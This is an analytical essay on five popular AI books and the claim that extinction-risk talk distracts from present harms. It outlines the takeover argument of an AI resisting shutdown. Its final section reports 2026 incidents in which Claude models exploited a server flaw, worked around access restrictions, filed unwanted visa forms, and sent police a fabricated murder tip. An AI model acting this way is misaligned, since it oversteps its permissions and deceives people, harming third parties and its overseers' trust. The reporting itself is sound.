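# Popular AI books that call extinction risk a distraction from present harms

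## The five books and the argument in outline

Many people who work on the social effects of artificial intelligence call warnings about human extinction a distraction. They point out that AI already does damage, much of it to people with little power, and argue that talk of extinction draws journalists, researchers and legislators away from it. This is the *distraction argument*. Some of its supporters add that the talk suits the companies that build AI. Supporters often cite popular books, and five come up repeatedly: *Weapons of Math Destruction*, *Artificial Unintelligence*, *Atlas of AI*, *AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con*. All five argue that AI does harm now, but they differ widely on extinction, and some say little about it.

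*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, though in this debate it mostly means extinction. *Present harms* are the damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, underpaid data work, surveillance and pollution. In *Investigating AI*, a doctoral thesis about two of her own books, the journalist Meredith Broussard (2025) recounts a typical case. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for robbery because a facial recognition system had misidentified him.

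The argument for extinction risk begins by supposing that engineers build a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Its goal turns out slightly different from the one they intended, because it is very hard to put everything people care about into a form a machine can use. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources. So the superintelligence resists anyone who tries to switch it off and takes what it can use, and it succeeds because it out-thinks the people trying to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made this argument widely known, gives the example of a machine that is built only to settle a mathematical conjecture and converts the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. The argument assumes that the system is that capable, pursues its goal that single-mindedly,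 and is beyond anyone's power to stop, but not that it is malicious or conscious. Sceptics have attacked each of the three assumptions.

### The books

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about the mathematical models that help decide who gets a job or a loan and how much people pay for insurance. O'Neil is a mathematician and data scientist who worked on Wall Street as a "quant", a builder of financial models, and later founded a company that audits algorithms. The book was a bestseller and made the longlist for the National Book Award.

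Broussard worked as a computer scientist before becoming a data journalist and a professor at New York University. *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) explains in plain language what computers can and cannot do. It criticizes *technochauvinism*, Broussard's word for the belief that the technological solution is always the best one.

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) starts at a lithium mine in Nevada and follows the industry through its raw materials, workers, data and government customers. Crawford studies AI's effects on society from both inside and outside the industry. In 2021 she was a senior principal researcher at Microsoft and a research professor at the University of Southern California (Metter, 2021, *Q&A with Microsoft Research's Kate Crawford on Her New Book*). On her website she sums up the subject as environmental damage, inequality and a drift toward undemocratic government.

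Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) to help readers tell AI that works from AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. Most of the book concerns prediction software, chatbots and content moderation, but one chapter is about whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

In *The AI Con* (2025), linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna regard "artificial intelligence" as a misleading name for ordinary automation. They are equally critical of those whom critics call *doomers*, who expect AI to be catastrophic, and *boosters*, who expect it to be wonderful.

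### From *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement

The order of events matters for reading these books, because the public argument about extinction changed character in the first half of 2023.

- July 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- September 2016: O'Neil publishes *Weapons of Math Destruction*.
- 2018: Broussard publishes *Artificial Unintelligence*.
- 2021: Crawford publishes *Atlas of AI*.
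- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- September 2024: Narayanan and Kapoor publish *AI Snake Oil*. A second edition follows a year later.
- May 2025: Bender and Hanna publish *The AI Con*.

Bostrom's book immediately found readers in the technology business. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. But the argument was still mostly about machines that nobody had seen. Then ChatGPT was released, and a great many people had soon talked to a machine that answered in fluent sentences. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) describes the chatbot as setting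 records for how fast it grew.

Within four months, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. People remember it for asking whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", but the same paragraph raises machine-made propaganda and the loss of jobs, and the demands include outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm that AI causes. Critics of present harms could have written much of that list. The letter's notes even cite one of their best-known papers directly above Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that paper, *On the Dangers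 of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised large language models.

The paper's four authors objected to being cited in the letter. In a reply that Axbom (2023) quotes at length, they wrote: "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". The summary at the top of the reply, which the research institute DAIR published as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, describes the harms as "real and present" and traces them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", meaning the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk's foundation was a major donor. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really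 should slow down a little*, Bender called the letter a "hot mess", arguing in part that this sort of doom-saying helps AI companies by making them look much more powerful than they are.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same day, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists scientists who did not run AI companies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists the heads of the leading laboratories, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's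 leaders did not sign.

The sentence doesn't mention present harms, which made it easy to criticise. The organisers had kept it short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and explained that people found the most severe ones hard to speak about. The press release also called for action on harms that people already feel, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among them. So the organisers did not ask anyone to set aside present harms, though the statement may still have had that effect.

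Three of the five books came out before any of this. When O'Neil and Broussard were writing, the AI that affected most people scored applications and recommended songs. Crawford knew the extinction argument, since the endnotes to the conclusion of *Atlas of AI* cite Bostrom, but in 2021 there was no joint warning signed by three laboratory heads. The charge of self-interest gets much of its appeal from the puzzle of why people who sell a product would announce that it might kill everyone, and only the last two books came out late enough to respond to that puzzle. Anyone who quotes the earlier three against the statement of May 2023 is using them in a debate they were not written for.

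### Three claims in one word

"Distraction" sounds like a single accusation. In practice it runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

The *attention claim* is that present harms get less attention than they would if nobody discussed extinction. Nobody can observe that alternative directly. Showing that extinction gets more headlines than wrongful arrests does not prove the claim, because the arrests might have had no more coverage without the discussion of extinction, or even less.

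The *motive claim* is that the companies that build AI spread extinction talk or benefit from it. These are different, because a company can profit from an alarm it did nothing to raise, and it can raise one that ends up costing it money.

The *likelihood premise* is the assumption that extinction by AI is too improbable, or too poorly understood, to deserve much attention. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible holds the first version, while someone who thinks nobody can reliably estimate the danger may hold only the second. The premise often goes unstated because the word "distraction" already suggests that the risk doesn't deserve attention.

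An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A chemical plant above a small town has leaked solvent into the wells for years. Now some people warn that the plant's main tank could burst and kill everyone in the valley, and the people who have been campaigning for clean water call the warning a distraction.

Suppose the tank really is corroding, and the owners deny it because the rumour is driving away customers. The town's only reporter drops the story of the wells to write about the tank. In this case the attention claim is true, but the motive claim and the likelihood premise are false.

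In another version of the case, the tank is still corroded but the other facts are different. The owners spread the warning themselves because they expect it to bring safety rules that a smaller rival cannot afford. The alarm draws reporters from the city, who learn about the wells while in town and give them more coverage than ever. In this version the motive claim is true, but the attention claim and the likelihood premise are false.

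Finally, suppose that only the likelihood premise is true. The tank is sound, but a retired engineer misread a gauge and raised the alarm in good faith. The owners lose business over it, and the local reporter is unimpressed and keeps writing about the wells.

Experiments and counts of news coverage bear on the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Company records and lobbying bear on the claim that AI companies promote such talk because they profit from it. Neither kind of evidence shows how likely extinction is, and evidence that the risk is real would not show that present harms are still getting attention.

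The books are unevenly divided among the three claims. Broussard relies on the likelihood premise. The American Library Association's review of *Artificial Unintelligence* reports her view that the AI of Hollywood films is computationally impossible, and in the 2025 thesis she still describes AI as "not an existential threat, merely another technology". Crawford's argument in *Atlas of AI* is close to both the attention claim and the motive claim but does not quite match either. John Slattery, who reviewed the book for Commonweal, reports that Crawford does not believe superintelligence is coming, but the book's case does not depend on how likely it is. It has more to do with *enchanted determinism*, a term Crawford coined with Alexander Campolo for treating AI as both magically inexplicable and reliably predictive, which shields its makers from responsibility.

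The table roughly shows which claims each book emphasizes. A dash means the author's case does not depend on the claim, though the book may mention it in passing.

| Book | Attention claim | Motive claim | Likelihood premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) | – | – | – |
| *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) | – | – | Yes: AI of the kind seen in films is impossible |
| *Atlas of AI* (2021) | In part: the talk hides who is responsible | In part: the talk shields AI's makers | Assumed more than argued |
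| *AI Snake Oil* (2024) | – | – | Yes: the risk is too poorly understood to steer policy |
| *The AI Con* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

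## O'Neil and Broussard on harm from ordinary software

The software in Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* is fairly simple. It scores teachers, sorts job applications and helps set the price of insurance. O'Neil objects to models that are at once opaque, large in scale and damaging, which she calls "weapons of math destruction". She does not object to mathematical models in general, and she approves of the way Google tests an advertisement on millions of people and learns from their clicks.

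A model is opaque if the people it is used to judge cannot find out how it works or do not know that it exists. It has scale if it can spread to affect a great many people, and it does damage if it works against their interests, for instance by causing them to lose a job or be refused a loan. These three properties make each other worse. A bad formula in one manager's spreadsheet hurts a few people, who can challenge it if they can see it. If a whole industry uses the same secret formula, the people it hurts cannot challenge it or apply elsewhere.

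### The Washington teachers

O'Neil's first example comes from the public schools of Washington, DC. When Adrian Fenty became mayor in 2007, only about half of the city's ninth graders went on to graduate from high school, and 8 percent of eighth graders were at grade level in mathematics. Fenty hired Michelle Rhee to run the schools. Rhee blamed bad teaching, and in 2009 she introduced a system called IMPACT to identify the bad teachers. The district fired the lowest-scoring 2 percent after the first school year and another 5 percent, or 206 people, after the second.

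Sarah Wysocki, one of the 206, had taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School for two years. Her principal and her pupils' parents thought highly of her. But half of her evaluation came from a "value-added" score, which is meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' progress. Mathematica Policy Research, a consultancy hired by the district, designed the model. It compares pupils' test results from one year to the next, adjusts for factors like poverty and learning disabilities, and attributes what remains to the teacher.

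O'Neil thinks the method of scoring teachers was unsound because a class has only 25 or 30 pupils. A child might do worse one year because of a bully or a brother in trouble with the police. Such effects would roughly cancel out over thousands of pupils, but in one classroom a few of them can decide the teacher's score.

Wysocki was also suspicious of her pupils' incoming scores. Many came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29 percent of pupils ranked as advanced readers, five times the district average, but many of them struggled to read simple sentences when classes began. Reporters at the *Washington Post* and *USA Today* later found a high rate of erased and corrected answers at 41 schools in the district, including Barnard. Teachers had reasons to cheat, since they could lose their jobs over poor results and earn bonuses of up to $8,000 for good ones.

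A doctored score can make the next teacher look bad. Suppose a child who reads at a level of 40 arrives with a doctored score of 60. After a year of good teaching, the child gets an accurate score of 50. The child has gained ten points, but the records show a loss of ten, and the model attributes the loss to the teacher.

O'Neil calls this explanation of Wysocki's score conceivable, and nobody proved it. Jason Kamras, the district official who dealt with the complaints, agreed that the erasures were "suggestive" but said that the evidence was inconclusive and that Wysocki had been fairly treated. O'Neil's main point holds either way, because the district had no means of finding out whether the model was right. The process went like this:

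1. The model gives a teacher a low score.
2. The district takes the score as proof of bad teaching and fires the teacher.
3. Nobody goes back to check whether the teacher was in fact bad.
4. By the district's own measure it now has fewer bad teachers, so the model appears to work.
5. The district keeps using the model, and any error in it carries over to next year's scores.

O'Neil writes that if Amazon started recommending lawn care books to teenage girls, clicks would collapse and its engineers would fix the fault. Nothing comparable happened when the district fired Wysocki, a good teacher. She found a new job within days at a school in a wealthy part of northern Virginia, so the lasting loss fell on the poorer school she had left.

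The Washington loop hid mistakes, but a second loop in the book, about credit scores, can cause the late payments that a bad score predicts. Some employers reject applicants with bad credit on the theory that people who pay their bills late will be unreliable workers. People who can't find work then fall further behind on their bills, and their scores drop again.

The Washington model meets all three of O'Neil's conditions. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, spent months asking Kamras how it worked, and he told her to wait for a technical report. Other troubled school districts were adopting similar plans, and teachers lost their jobs. But one of Mathematica's researchers, who had built such models for teachers in Washington and in Charleston, South Carolina, thought O'Neil overstated her case. Mathematica's *Beware hyped claims of WMD* concedes that value-added models have weaknesses and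 that watching for harmful uses is a public service. It also presents O'Neil as arguing that algorithms and mathematical models are destructive, which is a broader claim than she makes. Much of this disagreement is about how the scores are used. A rough score could reasonably prompt a principal to watch a lesson, but Washington made it half of the evaluation and fired people based on the result.

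O'Neil does not mention extinction or superintelligence in the introduction, where she sets out her argument, and none of the ten chapters is about either. After two chapters on models and her own disillusionment, the book covers college admissions, online advertising, criminal justice, hiring, working conditions, credit, insurance and politics. The title is a pun on weapons that can kill people by the million, and chapter titles such as "Civilian Casualties" keep the joke going, but the casualties are people who lose a job or a loan. So the book makes no distraction argument. It is a source for the harms that other people say are neglected. (Kate Crawford did state the distraction claim outright that year, in an essay.)

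O'Neil's book also offers a different explanation for the neglect. Scores like Wysocki's go unchallenged, she argues, because companies keep their models secret, mathematics intimidates people, and the victims are often poor. These reasons would apply even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. Washington fired Wysocki in 2011, three years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, when hardly anyone outside a small circle was discussing extinction by AI. Talk of extinction may have made the neglect worse after 2022, but it cannot have been the original cause.

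### General and narrow AI

Broussard briefly discusses the fear of machines in the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, where she divides AI into two kinds. General AI, "the Hollywood version", would power a robot butler, and might in theory become sentient and take over the government, or turn into the Terminator. Narrow AI is mathematics that does a particular job, and it is the only kind that exists. One of her examples is a model she builds in the book to show how machine learning is done, which predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic.

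Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, illustrates the limits Broussard has in mind with an Italian phrase that Google Translate rendered as "dead bathroom". An English speaker would guess that the bathroom is out of order, but the program was only predicting likely words from millions of earlier translations and could not detect that the result was nonsense. Aggarwal takes the book's lesson to be that machines will never be intelligent in the sense of having consciousness, common sense or imagination.

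In the fourth chapter, after explaining how software recommends songs, Broussard writes that the process "shouldn't make anyone think that the machines are going to rise up". This is a claim about how likely a takeover is. She doesn't say there that fearing one takes attention away from anything, or that anybody profits from the fear.

The remark is obviously right about song recommendations, but ruling out extinction risk also requires assuming that nobody will build anything much more capable. Broussard supplied such a premise in 2018, when she wrote that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s. Many did, but DeepMind's founders set out to build it in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014.

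Another weakness of the division is that Broussard's general AI combines broad ability with consciousness and a will of its own, as film robots usually do. A machine could have broad ability without the other two. ChatGPT does not need to be conscious to translate, write code or explain a tax form. Broussard says of the computer that "it has no sentience, and it has no soul", which is a good answer to the Terminator but does not address Bostrom's conjecture-solving machine, since that machine needs neither.

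Judging future machines by present ones is also a problem. In 2007 Broussard rode in a self-driving car that, by her account, almost killed her in a Boeing parking lot. In 2018 she conceded that the technology had come a long way, but wrote that it still didn't work as well as a human brain and that a self-driving school bus was guaranteed to crash. Two years later Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. A taxi service in one sunny city doesn't show whether a self-driving school bus would crash, but it suggests that a limit that looks fundamental may be temporary.

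Evidence that simple systems do harm is not evidence that advanced ones would be safe. People who cite O'Neil and Broussard against warnings of extinction often seem to assume otherwise, reasoning that the danger from advanced AI must be imaginary because the real danger is ordinary software. If anything, the Washington case slightly supports the warnings. The district wanted good teaching, rewarded test scores, and apparently got doctored answer sheets. The argument for extinction risk starts from the same difficulty of specifying what people want. The resemblance is limited, because the scoring model had no means of resisting anyone and the district could have dropped it at the end of any school year.

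### Technochauvinism and the founders of the field

Broussard's book mainly criticizes the faith in technological solutions that she calls technochauvinism. To find out why pupils in Philadelphia kept failing standardized tests, she built an AI system to compare the books that schools owned with the ones their pupils needed. She found that the companies that made the most important tests also published textbooks containing many of the answers, and that poor districts could not afford these books. A book would have helped those pupils more than a computer. Broussard is not hostile to technology, since she used AI to find this out, but she wants people to choose the right tool, even when that is a printed book.

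In a chapter called "People Problems", Broussard traces this attitude to particular men, especially Marvin Minsky, whom many call the father of artificial intelligence, and to the counterculture of the 1960s. In her account, the dreams of a few individuals shaped the science, the way the industry talks about itself and the law. For instance, she thinks the internet has no national territories because many of the people who made it hoped to create a world beyond government. Science fiction is also part of this history. Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer kills most of the crew.

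Broussard is much harsher about the present industry. In a passage that the online reviewer RexLegendi quotes in *Sense and nonsene in AI*, she describes "a small, elite group of men who tend to overestimate their mathematical abilities", who have shut out women and people of colour and want to make science fiction real. Aggarwal likes the book but finds it moralistic at times. She thinks it may blame Silicon Valley too much for wider injustices, citing Broussard's suggestion that the drug culture there fuelled the national opioid crisis.

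This is close to the motive claim, but Broussard is explaining why these men want to build intelligent machines and expect so much of them. She does not say that companies spread fear of extinction or make money from it, and few appeared to be doing either in 2018. Her account also can't show that the ambition will fail, since some engineers have built things they first read about in novels.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had recently made a related argument, suggesting that billionaires such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk imagine a superintelligence that stops at nothing because that is how they built their own businesses. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and even work on the same principle, but nobody would conclude from this that fusion power will never exist. Likewise,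 a resemblance between ruthless companies and an imagined machine does not show that the machine is impossible. The reply is to Chiang, not Broussard, but it applies equally to the idea that a forecast must be wrong because it came from science fiction.

### What they have said since 2022

Broussard's next book, *More than a Glitch* (2023), is about race, gender and disability bias built into technology. She argues that discriminatory software is usually more serious than a glitch, a passing fault that a programmer can ignore. One chapter concerns the International Baccalaureate, which awards a school diploma recognized around the world. It used an algorithm to generate grades, and some students from poorer families lost college places or credit as a result. In another chapter, Broussard describes running her own mammograms through an open-source cancer-detection program, which worked, though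 not in the way she had expected. Her summary of the book in the thesis includes policing, mortgages and medical racism, and does not mention extinction.

The book came out within weeks of the pause letter, so interviewers were bound to ask about the larger fears. In an April 2023 Marketplace interview, *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says*, the presenter mentioned that some experts wanted a timeout to evaluate the harms AI could cause. Broussard replied that nobody had to look far to find some. Her answer is compatible with the letter, which also asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm.

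Broussard came nearer to the attention claim three days later, in Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), where she said that stories about AI should focus "not on what's imaginary, but what's real". She had just described a "glorious AI-driven future" in which computers do the dull work and nobody has to talk to anyone else, so she was rejecting a pleasant fantasy rather than warnings of extinction. Her advice could also apply to unpleasant fantasies, but it is advice about which stories to tell, not a finding that stories about extinction have reduced coverage of anything else.

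In June, less than three weeks after the extinction statement, Broussard gave a shorter answer in The Markup's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* (2023), saying that AI is just math. She has used this point for years to reassure people who find computers intimidating, and it works well for that. But it is a weak argument about danger, because the software that guides a missile is also just math, and describing what AI consists of leaves open what it can do.

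Broussard's clearest statement that AI is not an existential threat is in the 2025 thesis. In October 2024 she gave the text of *Artificial Unintelligence* to NotebookLM, a Google chatbot, and asked for a summary of each chapter. The first summary ended with the hope of a future in which technology "enhances, rather than threatens, our lives". Broussard objected that she would never have written "threatens", which she found needlessly dramatic, and that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is not an existential threat.

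The rest of the experiment is typical of how she argues. She had written about kindergarteners counting the pockets in their classroom, and NotebookLM turned this into children collecting pocket money. She explains that the model picks the statistically likely next word, and that "pocket money" is a far more common phrase than "pocket data". She concluded from mistakes like this that such systems produce mediocre prose. That may well have been true in 2024, but the same program had summarized a whole book and then, when she asked, criticized its own summaries. Those abilities are hard to call narrow in the sense she gave the word in 2018, and the thesis does not revisit the division.

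People can have a low opinion of today's AI and still take extinction risk seriously. Aggarwal recommends *Artificial Unintelligence* and a book by Gary Marcus, Broussard's colleague at New York University, for making expectations of AI more realistic. The writer Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, describes Marcus as probably the best-known sceptic about how far AI is advancing. Marcus nevertheless signed the pause letter, and he has said that even a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe would deserve attention. In the same piece, Leslie accepts that present problems are real but denies that this makes talk of catastrophe a distraction.

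O'Neil has made no comparably well-known statement about extinction, and her place in the debate owes much to how others have classified her. An essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, contrasts "doomsayers" with "reformers" and lists O'Neil and Broussard among the reformers. Its example of what reformers worry about is contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. O'Neil probably shares that worry, but the essay's classification is not evidence that she thinks extinction is unlikely or a distraction.

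## Crawford on how talk of superintelligence shifts blame to machines

Kate Crawford made the distraction argument in June 2016, nearly seven years before the extinction statement, in a New York Times article titled *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She began with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about "the singularity", the moment when machines become smarter than humans, had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Crawford called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant sexism, racism and other discrimination in software that people were already using. One of her examples was Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas (passage reposted in Scherlund, 2016).

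Crawford also wrote, as quoted by Boing Boing, that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced bias had more immediate threats to fear. Her reasoning seems to be that men who have never been refused a loan or flagged to the police by an algorithm don't notice the harm algorithms do, so they imagine one powerful enough to threaten them too.

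This is psychologically plausible and may help explain why rich men fund one kind of research and not another, but it has no bearing on whether they are right about extinction risk. Comfortable people may also worry more than others about asteroids, but that doesn't change the chance of an impact. Extinction would also kill the people Crawford was defending.

In October 2016 Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote a more careful piece for the journal Nature, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They had helped organise four workshops on AI for the White House that year. The blind spot was that researchers had no agreed way to measure AI's lasting effects on people, although hospitals, courts and employers already used it. The article's opening summary describes fears about the future as "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems".

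Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to do what they called social-systems analysis, which means studying how a system affects everyone it touches, from its design to its regulation. One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in its records of patients who had needed further care, and the program rated them as low risk. Nobody could explain this fault without knowing how the hospital treated its patients.

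Extinction is a small part of the article. It comes up under "thought experiments", together with the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Commentators had been applying the puzzle to driverless cars, and Crawford and Calo complained that it didn't help with larger questions, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead. They objected to a taste for hypothetical cases in general, though they considered thought experiments valuable but insufficient.

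The article also contains a remark that counts against its own summary. Crawford and Calo write that many AI researchers reject the idea of a singularity because the field is too young, and that even these researchers support putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. Worry about the singularity cannot be why these researchers overlooked present harms. Their enthusiasm for their own work, which Crawford and Calo mention, seems a likelier explanation.

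### The twins in *Atlas of AI*

By 2021 Crawford had a more interesting argument. Near the start of the conclusion of *Atlas of AI*, she describes two ways of talking about the technology. Utopians offer computation as the solution to every problem. Dystopians blame algorithms for bad outcomes "as though they are independent agents", and at the extreme they expect a superintelligence that will dominate or destroy humans. Crawford calls the two outlooks "metaphysical twins" because both treat power as something inside the machine. (Emily Bender and Alex Hanna later paired boosters and doomers in much the same way.) Crawford argues that people who see AI as society's redemption or its ruin can ignore austerity, racial inequality and the exploitation of workers.

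In 2016 Crawford objected that worry about superintelligence used up attention. In the book she objects that it misleads people about who is doing what to whom. A newspaper that gave equal space to extinction and wrongful arrests could still mislead readers in this way if it reported that an algorithm got Robert Williams arrested in Detroit but left out the officers who relied on the match and the company that sold them the software.

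The theory behind the passage comes from *Enchanted Determinism*, a 2020 paper by Alexander Campolo and Crawford. Campolo and Crawford note that leading researchers often describe deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, as magic or alchemy because nobody can fully explain why it works so well. Yet companies and governments use it to make confident predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Campolo and Crawford distinguish talk of magic from ordinary hype because people use it when a system succeeds, whereas hype covers up a product's failings.

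Campolo and Crawford's first case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Lee said the program's 37th move in the second game had left him speechless. A Wired reporter wrote of machines capable of "moments of genius", and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later compared a successor to an alien playing chess. Campolo and Crawford describe AlphaGo as mathematical optimization on an enormous scale, run on expensive computers by a company that stood to profit. That description is accurate, but the program still beat Lee. In the book, Crawford explains the surprising moves by saying that such programs can play and analyse far more games than any human can, which is also a good explanation of why they play Go better than people do.

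If a hospital had relied on the pneumonia program and a patient with asthma had died at home, talk of superintelligence might have shifted blame to the program.

1. The managers point out that the program predicts complications better than any doctor, so it was reasonable to trust it.
2. They add that nobody, including the programmers, understands how it reaches its conclusions.
3. Everyone starts to say that the program made the decision.
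4. The family now has a culprit it cannot sue, and the managers ask, in Campolo and Crawford's phrase, "how could we have known?"

Somebody could have known about the fault, because it came from the hospital's own admissions policy. People made that policy, chose the records and used the program on patients.

Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk about AI in this way, but they offer much less evidence that anyone has escaped blame as a result. Their case studies cover games, doctored images that fool image-recognition software, and an attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. No court or regulator excuses a company in any of them.

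The article is mainly about optimism, and its argument is harder to apply to fear. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the experts Campolo and Crawford quote calling deep learning "a kind of magic", later signed the pause letter. People who fear losing control of AI think developers should stop making these systems more powerful because nobody understands them. By this reasoning, ignorance does not excuse developers for any harm the systems cause, because they should not have gone ahead without understanding them.

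### Mines, workers and data

In much of *Atlas of AI*, Crawford tries to put people and places back into the story. She compares DeepMind's diagram of what AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, learned about Go with the blueprint for the first data center that Google both owned and operated, at The Dalles in Oregon. The diagram shows no machines, workers, money or carbon emissions. The blueprint shows three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, which according to a 2008 estimate would use enough energy for 82,000 homes. Google's lobbyists negotiated with local officials for six months and got tax exemptions and a guarantee of cheap power. A reader who starts from the blueprint is more likely to ask who agreed to those terms and who paid for them.

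The chapters on mining, labor and data also describe things that people decided to do. At Silver Peak, Nevada, a company pumps lithium brine out of the ground and leaves it to dry in ponds. Crowdworkers in India do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some of which make software look more automatic than it is. Some warehouse and delivery workers wear wristbands that vibrate when they make a mistake. Companies and researchers took photographs of people's faces from streets and social media to train facial recognition systems. A person who thinks of AI as a mind without a body is unlikely to ask who made these decisions.

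The lithium chapter is less persuasive as an account of AI. By Crawford's own figures, a phone battery contains about three-tenths of an ounce of lithium, while a Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds, roughly as much as 7,000 phones. The mine is therefore more relevant to electric cars than to AI. The data center and the crowdworkers are better examples, since AI companies could hardly do without them.

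Crawford does not always follow her own advice about describing AI as an agent. She writes that AI "extracts far more from us and the planet than is widely known", and that it "seeks to systematize the unsystematizable". Yet readers of the book are unlikely to conclude that she is excusing Google. Whether such wording shifts the blame depends on what the writer says about the people behind the machine.

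### The incidents of 2026

When Crawford wrote the book, few people had encountered an AI system that seemed to act on its own. By 2026 companies were selling agents, programs that carry out a task by operating websites and other software. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases from tests and internal work in which the company's Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little damage, but some involved American government websites.

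One of the forms went to the police. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information and claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

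Other models had applied for American visas. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that one test model submitted 19 applications through a public State Department form in August and one in May. The department processed none of them.

The police held technology companies responsible for preventing events like these. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that "technology companies" must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, which is a complaint about a company's monitoring. If Crawford is right about where talk of rogue machines leads, officials should instead have treated these events as something the AI did, with nobody in particular to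 blame.

A White House task force was blunter, telling every AI company to report such incidents at once and repair the harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that it wanted documents on subjects including security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is asking about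 what the companies did and what they told their customers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of the same two companies, whose models had hacked other organizations' systems during tests.

The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. Few terms make AI sound more magical, but the officials who used this one still held the companies responsible.

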